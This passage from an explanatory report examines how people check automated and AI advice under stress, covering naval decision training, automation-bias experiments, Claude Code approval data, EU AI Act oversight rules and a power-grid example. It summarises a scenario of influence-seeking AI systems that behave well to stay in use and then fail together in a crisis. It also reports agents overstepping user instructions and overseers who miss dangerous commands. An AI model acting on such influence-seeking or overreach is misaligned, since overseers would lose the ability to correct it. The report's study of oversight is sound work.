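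The main results appeared in a 1998 book edited by the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas. Some of the work concerned teams. Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* describes an experiment in which members of three-person teams under stress thought less about the team and more about their own tasks. Teams whose members had learned to give each other feedback, and had practised it in a realistic simulation, kept a broader view and performed better under stress than untrained teams.

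The programme also designed new displays that brought together the evidence about an aircraft and set out possible explanations for it, so that an officer could compare the case for an attack with the case for a harmless flight. Such a display might have helped the Vincennes's officers. But it also gives automated advice, and a hurried officer could accept its first explanation without reading the rest.

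### Arguing against the first impression

The programme's most direct attempt to improve checking was a course in critical thinking. For *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) analysed nine real incidents in which officers had to decide whether to attack an aircraft or vessel of unknown intent. They based the course on what the more experienced officers did, and called the method STEP:

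1. *Story.* The officer assumes that the current assessment is right and works out what should already have happened, what should be happening now and what should happen next.
2. *Test.* The officer compares this story with the known facts, looks for evidence that conflicts with it, and tries to explain each conflict.
3. *Evaluate.* The officer asks whether these explanations are believable. If they are not, the officer builds a different story.
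4. *Plan.* The officer prepares for the possibility that the best story so far is wrong.

In one of the incidents, an aircraft appeared close to a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew towards it, ignored a radio warning and then began to circle. An officer suspected an attack, but an attacker had no obvious reason to circle, and the best explanation he could find was that its radar had broken. The captain wondered whether it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular manoeuvre that identified returning friendly aircraft, but he still had the crew watch it and prepare weapons. Both explanations involved broken equipment, but the captain's was more believable and turned out to be correct.

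The course also included a "crystal ball" exercise. An instructor told the officer that, according to an infallible crystal ball, the officer's conclusion was false even though every observation behind it was true, and asked how that could be. The instructor then said that the explanation was wrong too and asked for another. A doctor could similarly assume that an AI system's diagnosis is wrong and ask what else would produce the same test results.

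Teaching people to explain away conflicting evidence is risky, because the Vincennes's crew already did this. Cohen and colleagues compare each explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. The officer should then abandon the story, but the method doesn't specify how many explanations are too many. The method also depends on accurate facts, because an officer who has heard that a climbing aircraft is descending will find no conflict to explain.

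### Whether there is time to check

Officers on the course learned that they should usually act at once unless all three of these conditions hold: the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or puzzling. This roughly follows the rule that the benefits of a check should outweigh its drawbacks.

None of the three conditions covers how likely a check is to reveal the error. An officer could therefore be right that there is time to check, but spend it on a check that cannot help, much as the Patriot crew did when they asked the silent Tornado to identify itself.

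Experienced officers also found more time to think. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking once an aircraft came within the published range of its weapons. More experienced ones considered the ranges at which that enemy had actually fired in the past, and whether the aircraft would have to do something visible, such as change altitude, before firing.

Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. In the first experiment, 40 officers took a 90-minute version while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, 35 officers took tests before and after about four hours of training, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers paused a simulated air-defence exercise three times and asked the officers written questions about one aircraft or vessel.

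| Average per pause | Untrained (first experiment) | Trained (first experiment) | Before (second experiment) | After (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence listed | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of that evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All the gains in the second experiment were statistically significant, but in the first only the gain in conflicting evidence was. Trained officers in the first experiment were also about twice as likely to make a contingency plan. Officers did not become less confident, and *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports the same for an Army version of the course.

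In each experiment, the course improved accuracy in only one of the two scenarios. In that scenario, 77% of trained officers in the first experiment agreed with the assessment of an expert, the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios, compared with 43% of untrained ones. In the second experiment, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, though the rise was significant only at the first pause. The researchers also took growing agreement among the officers as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence, since several members of the Vincennes's crew wrongly agreed that the airliner was descending.

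These tests show that officers can find contrary evidence when they are asked to list it and the exercise stops while they write. Nobody on the Vincennes paused the battle to ask what might be wrong with the report that the aircraft was descending. The researchers noticed that after about 30 minutes of practice, trainees began to raise exceptions without the crystal ball prompt, but this was in a classroom.

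### Three phases of stress exposure training

Stress exposure training focuses on the stress itself. Navy researchers adapted it from stress inoculation, which clinical psychologists had developed to treat phobias, anger and pain. Driskell and Johnston divide it into three phases.

In the information phase, trainees learn how they are likely to feel, what is likely to happen, and what they can do about it. Someone who expects a pounding heart may be less distracted by it. In an experiment by Inzana and colleagues (1996), people who received this kind of information before a stressful computer task were less anxious and more confident, and made fewer errors, than people who received only general instructions.

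In the skills phase, trainees practise the skills the job will require under stress, such as controlling their breathing, returning to a task after a distraction, or deciding which of several tasks matters most. In the final phase, they use these skills while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure or other stressors. Starting with intense stress could stop trainees from learning the task and leave them expecting to fail.

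One common way to train skills is to drill a response well past the point where a trainee first gets it right. Drilled responses need less attention, so stress disrupts them less, but a drilled person may also persist with a response that is no longer correct. The Patriot crews who had practised rote drills faced this risk. A trainee drilled in checking may likewise learn to press the "verify" button automatically without taking in the answer. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, found that the gain in retention from extra drilling disappeared after about five or six weeks, so they recommended further training every three or four weeks.

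Another finding from this research seems to contradict the critical-thinking course. Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) taught one group to search for information systematically and another to consider only a few options, search in no fixed order and decide quickly. The second group did better on a task designed to resemble naval decisions. In the experiment with electric shocks, Keinan had treated much the same behaviour as a sign that threat was harming people's decisions.

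The two results are compatible if a quick search suits some situations and a thorough one suits others. But neither the critical-thinking experiments nor this one tested whether officers under stress can tell which kind of search they need.

### Less anxiety and better performance

In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of stress inoculation with a total of 1,837 participants. They calculated the correlation between receiving the training and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a more familiar form, assuming that the trained and untrained groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

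| Outcome | Comparisons | Correlation | Trained people in the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about a specific task, such as an exam | 19 | 0.51 | 72% |
| General anxiety at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 66% |
| Actual performance | 11 | 0.30 | 62% |

The training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance, though the gain in performance is still worth having. More sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance further. Imagining the stressful situation did more to reduce anxiety about the task, while physically practising the coping skills did more to improve performance. A trainer who judges a course by how calm people feel afterwards could therefore choose exercises that do less to improve performance.

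Only one of the performance comparisons came from outside a laboratory, and only two used a control group that spent a similar amount of time on another activity. Too few studies had increased the stress gradually for Saunders and colleagues to test whether doing so helped. Their results therefore support the general approach but provide little evidence about the final phase of stress exposure training, which is meant to prepare people for real stressful situations.

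*Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a later review of training under pressure in fields such as sport and policing, found an average improvement of about two-thirds of a standard deviation after excluding one extreme result. It calls for tests of how long the benefit lasts and whether it appears in real competitions or incidents.

### New stressors, new tasks and a real aircraft

Trainers can't predict what an emergency will involve, so stress training is more useful if it carries over to unfamiliar conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, measured people's performance before training, after training, and again under new conditions. In the first experiment, people who had trained with noise then worked under time pressure, and vice versa. In the second, people switched to a task they had not trained on. They kept the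 benefits of the training in both experiments.

These results are encouraging, but the new conditions were fairly mild. Noise and time pressure are ordinary laboratory stressors, and moving from one to the other is a much smaller change than moving from a classroom to a burning ship. The experiments also measured general task performance, so people might have become faster and calmer without checking anything more carefully.

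In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown to learn in a simulator with or without stress training. They then flew a real aircraft under stress, and the group with stress training flew better. Because of the random assignment and real flight, this is some of the best evidence that stress training works outside a simulator. But the participants only had to control the aircraft, so the study did not test whether stress training helps people catch wrong advice.

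### Practice with automation that fails

People can also practise with the mistakes an automated system is likely to make. Cohen and colleagues adapted their course for helicopter crews who used a computerised decision aid, and taught them to vary how they used its advice according to the stakes, the time available and how much they trusted it. They did not report whether the crews then accepted fewer of its mistakes.

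Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did test this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They used the life-support simulation from Manzey's other work, in which an automated aid announces and diagnoses faults. They told all 24 participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice. In the test that followed, it missed two more faults and misdiagnosed the last one. The researchers excluded one person who had not followed instructions.

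| | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no fault had been announced | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice with faults that the automation missed greatly reduced omission errors at the first unannounced fault. By the second, the group without this practice had caught up, apparently because the first fault had taught them the same lesson. The practice taught people that lesson before the test, which matters in a hospital or on a warship, where the first missed alarm could kill someone.

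But this practice did not reduce commission errors. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of participants carried out the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. One in five of those participants had opened every relevant reading and still followed the aid.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice instead of missing faults. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not check the system more when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function that had failed and trusted the other function as much as before.

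Trainers would therefore need to include every important kind of failure. This is feasible for an aid with two functions but much harder for an AI system that summarises reports, translates messages and recommends actions, because it may fail in ways the trainers have never seen.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but training can reduce some errors. Teaching Skitka's participants about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors, and practice with missed faults reduced only omission errors. Combining the two might reduce both kinds of error, but these experiments did not test that.

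### Training for surprises

Pilots who know which emergency is coming can prepare their response, as Flight 447's co-pilots had done in their stall training. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared predictable simulator training with training that used varied scenarios pilots could not predict. According to PsyPost (2018), pilots from the unpredictable training used the throttle and airspeed more effectively when they later faced a surprise.

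*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, appears to describe the same experiment. The experiment involved 21 airline pilots, and each group flew for only half an hour in training. Airlines could make a change that small, since it mainly means rearranging sessions they already run.

Landman and colleagues conclude that unpredictable training carries over to unexpected situations in flight, but they also tested the pilots' response to surprise in a simulator. Pilots in an experiment expect something to happen, whereas Flight 447's crew had been cruising at night for hours. The study measured how well pilots flew, which matters most when automation hands over control, but did not test whether they would question a wrong instruction from a system that was still working.

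Landman also suggested teaching pilots to analyse a surprising situation step by step. In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) worked with the airline KLM to develop a simple technique for such moments and a session to teach it. Such a routine could leave pilots a few seconds for checking, if they remember to use it when startled.

### Testing the habit of checking

None of these experiments directly tested whether people keep up the habit of checking advice in a real emergency. Bahner and colleagues recorded what people checked unprompted, but nobody was in danger and the test came straight after the practice. The trainee pilots faced a stressful real flight but had no advice to check. As of 2026, there still appear to be very few trials in which people undergo stress training and then receive flawed advice from an AI system.

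Real emergencies provide little evidence of whether the training works, because they are rare and seldom have a comparison group. In 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, mistook a friendly jet for a missile. This does not show that the Navy's training failed, because it is unclear what training those sailors had received, and nobody counts the occasions when a trained crew checks a report and holds fire.

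Following people for long enough is also difficult. *Enhancing Decision-Making Under Stress Among Sailors*, a Navy pilot study, found that a ship's command could fit resilience training into its schedule, but so many sailors dropped out before the follow-up that the results were uncertain. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) notes that there are still few ways to measure decisions made under uncertainty, and that full military exercises take too much time and effort to give people frequent practice.

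A navy could test the training more realistically by planting an error in a routine exercise months later. For example, the combat system could label a climbing airliner as an attacking fighter while the crew were dealing with gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship's computers would record whether anyone opened the altitude read-out before the captain decided to fire. If half of untrained crews and 70% of trained crews checked the altitude, researchers would need about 93 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Few navies have that many warships, but researchers could test several crews a week in simulators ashore.

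## Human approval of AI actions at the peak of an emergency

There is almost no direct evidence on whether people keep checking AI systems in a real emergency, but companies and researchers have begun to measure how people check them in ordinary use. The largest measurements are of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve such steps before taking them, so its records show how approving every action works in practice.

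### Approval rates on ordinary days

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

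To find out whether people were checking requests before approving them, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more others.

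Because the vendor planted the error, the experiment measured over-reliance directly. Anthropic mentions no deadline or threat, so repetition alone may be enough to make people check less. But the people who approved fastest would also have been the most likely to reach 50 requests, so part of the decline may be due to which people got that far.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures comparing human review with auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, to explain why auto mode would become the default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had earlier reported, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that auto mode missed 17% of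 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps, although they averaged only about eight seconds per decision.

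Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan also counted some harmless choices as failures. For example, 30 of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

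Neither experiment tested the effect of a deadline, but some software developers say that deadlines make them check less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and other software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. An emergency is both hurried and important, so these answers do not show whether people would check more or less during one. People may also describe their own habits inaccurately.

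Users can also stop checking an agent's actions by changing a setting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and linked 105 to weaknesses in user review. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to their files.

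In 80 cases, users had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to their files.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share exceeds 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops) that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%.

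Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more correction. The figures show that many of them are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

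### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
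- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

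These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU AI Omnibus* lists biometrics and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030.

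An emergency affects some of these duties more than others. Before an emergency, engineers can design a safe halt and organisations can teach people about automation bias, although such teaching only partly helped Skitka's students. But overseers need time to interpret each recommendation and decide whether to override it. Article 14 gives them the power to override but sets no minimum review time or number of staff. It does require oversight to suit the system's "context of use", which a regulator could read as requiring enough staff for foreseeable emergencies.

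The two-person check takes the most staff time, but no one may act until it is complete. A shortage of reviewers therefore delays decisions rather than leaving them unchecked. This protects people from false matches but risks losing time when a correct match is urgent. Separate verification may also work better than the shared checking in Skitka's two-person crews.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but the figures from Claude Code support the concern.

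### Failures that come together

Human review is easiest when errors occur one at a time. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how they might occur at the same time. In his scenario, companies, governments and armies depend on AI systems, some of which learned in training to seek influence. These systems behave well as long as doing so keeps them in use. Occasional failures reveal a risk, but nobody can tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. Eventually, society could no longer recover if many systems failed at once.

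Christiano expects the failure to come during a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. The strain itself can set off the first failures. As a few systems malfunction and the disruption spreads, other systems have to work in conditions increasingly unlike those they were trained in. Christiano thinks frightened people would probably make mistakes too, adding to the damage.

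Christiano bases this scenario on reasoning rather than data, and acknowledges that any precise version of it is very unlikely. The most debatable part is the idea that AI systems would exploit a crisis, because systems that had gained influence might also lose it in a general collapse. But the peak of an emergency matters even if no system seeks influence, because systems designed for ordinary conditions tend to fail together in extraordinary ones. Their good record would then be least informative at the peak, when people would also have little time to check other evidence.

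### A storm and a power grid

Suppose two operators run a regional power grid with an AI system that recommends switching lines, adjusting generators and disconnecting customers. On a normal day, it makes 12 recommendations an hour, and 2% are wrong. Then a storm brings down several transmission lines. The system now makes 120 recommendations an hour, and 10% are wrong because damaged sensors are sending false readings. The number of wrong recommendations has risen fiftyfold, from about one every four hours to 12 an hour.

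A full review catches every wrong recommendation but takes two minutes, so the operators can review 60 an hour between them. If they spend one minute on each, they can review all 120, but they catch only a third of the wrong ones and reject a tenth of the right ones. If they monitor with a veto, each action goes ahead after three minutes unless someone stops it. Without the system, they can work out and carry out 24 actions an hour by hand. The table shows the results after one hour.

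| Human role | Right actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, with full reviews | 54 | 0 |
| Approving each action, with one-minute reviews | 97 | 8 |
| Monitoring with a veto, with full reviews of half the actions | 108 | 6 |
| Taking over by hand | 24 at most | Depends on the operators' skill |
| Halting the system, with nobody taking over | 0 | 0 |

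The best role for the operators depends on the emergency. The veto allows 54 more right actions and six more wrong ones than approval after full reviews, so it is the better choice unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as delaying a right one. Delay may be the greater danger if the grid will collapse within minutes, but the operators should wait for the review if a wrong action could electrocute a repair crew.

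### Approving each action

Operators who must approve every action will be under great pressure to shorten their reviews, because the queue would grow by 60 recommendations an hour if they reviewed each one fully. They will probably do so and let more errors through. The evidence that operators would miss more errors in shorter reviews is fairly strong. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands on an ordinary day, and Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure increased over-reliance when people saw the advice before answering. The results are less certain to apply to grid operators, who know their network and would have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

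Following the system quickly may also be right. In the example, one-minute reviews stop four wrong actions but also about 11 right ones. The reviews do more good than harm only if allowing a wrong action is at least 2.7 times as harmful as blocking a right one. Otherwise, the operators would do better to approve everything, much as people in some deadline experiments did well by following a reliable aid.

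Asking operators about fewer actions could help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a computer model of reviewers who tire to argue that sending them more decisions can make a system less safe. The paper did not test this on people, but the result fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. The operators could decide before the storm which actions the system may take alone and which it may never take, but they would have to avoid deferring most of those decisions. When Yan let participants write such rules, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

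An AI reviewer could also take over some of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode performed as well late in a session as early on, and it could presumably handle a tenfold increase more easily than two people. But if the reviewer used the same damaged sensors as the system it was checking, both could make the same mistake.

### Monitoring with a veto

Operators with a veto will probably stop actions that look strange but miss wrong actions that look routine. The main evidence is a flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which busy people neglected a steady automated system. Watching an agent can itself be demanding. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which overseeing agents helped people avoid manipulative screens but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

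The inference is moderately strong for a system that keeps working smoothly, but an emergency might make the system's failures more obvious. People in the same simulator caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied. Grid operators who saw the system make two absurd recommendations might then watch it much more closely. The prediction is therefore most worrying when the errors are plausible, for example because a broken sensor reported a believable voltage.

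The length of the veto period also matters. If actions went ahead after one minute, operators could not finish a two-minute review. Operators of the Patriot missile system faced a similar problem in its automatic mode. A grid operator could set a longer delay for irreversible actions, provided that the system labels them correctly.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes measuring how busy operators are and sending them decisions accordingly, instead of assuming a "tireless reviewer". This would make better use of operators' attention, but it would not add capacity when all of them were already busy.

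### Taking over

If an AI system running a power grid disconnects in the middle of a storm, operators may act quickly but badly, especially if they rarely run the grid by hand. The clearest supporting case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called operators' loss of practice an "irony of automation", and Mitchell and colleagues think it applies to AI agents too.

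There is reasonably good evidence that lack of practice makes takeovers worse, but one crash cannot show how often takeovers fail, and crews in similar incidents kept control. Operators might also be able to stabilise the grid with a few crude actions, without reproducing the system's work as the example assumes they must. Disconnecting one district could replace 30 finer adjustments, though it would leave more homes without power. Two operators who had practised this in unpredictable drills might manage well with only 24 actions an hour.

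Operators would still find it hardest to take over suddenly at the peak of the emergency. The system could instead return some tasks as soon as its sensors began to give conflicting readings, while the operators had time to learn which lines were down. But it might not detect the problem early enough if the false readings matched each other.

### Halting the system

People are likely to halt a failing system too late if its errors are hard to tell from the damage the emergency is causing. If a district loses power during a storm, operators may blame the storm before they suspect the recommendation to switch off the district's line. This is the weakest of the four predictions, because none of the experiments on stress and deadlines gave people a stop button and measured when they used it. An obvious error might instead lead operators to halt a useful system too soon. In the online maze experiments,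 people in a simulated emergency were quicker to abandon a robot that had visibly failed.

A simple calculation shows why the choice is difficult. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, E the harm from a wrong action and L the harm from losing a right one. If nobody can review the recommendations, halting is better than letting the system continue when

w × E > (1 − w) × L, or E / L > (1 − w) / w

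When 2% of recommendations are wrong, halting the system is justified only if a wrong action does more than 49 times as much harm as losing a right one. When 10% are wrong, the threshold falls to nine times. If the true ratio is 20, the operators should halt the system during the storm, but they will keep it running if they still assume its normal error rate. Fully reviewing even a few randomly chosen recommendations would help to correct that assumption.

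The main argument against halting is that the operators would lose the 108 right actions when they needed them most. In the example, slow approval is clearly better than a halt, since both let no errors through but slow approval still allows 54 right actions. A halt makes more sense when the operators cannot trust their own readings and so cannot review anything properly.

The safety of a halt also depends on what happens to the grid afterwards. Waymo's cars could pull over and park during the San Francisco blackout, but a grid must keep supply and demand in balance after its software stops. Stopping the software without a prepared fallback could cause the blackout that the operators were trying to prevent. They need one ready, such as fixed settings that keep hospitals supplied and disconnect other customers in a known order.
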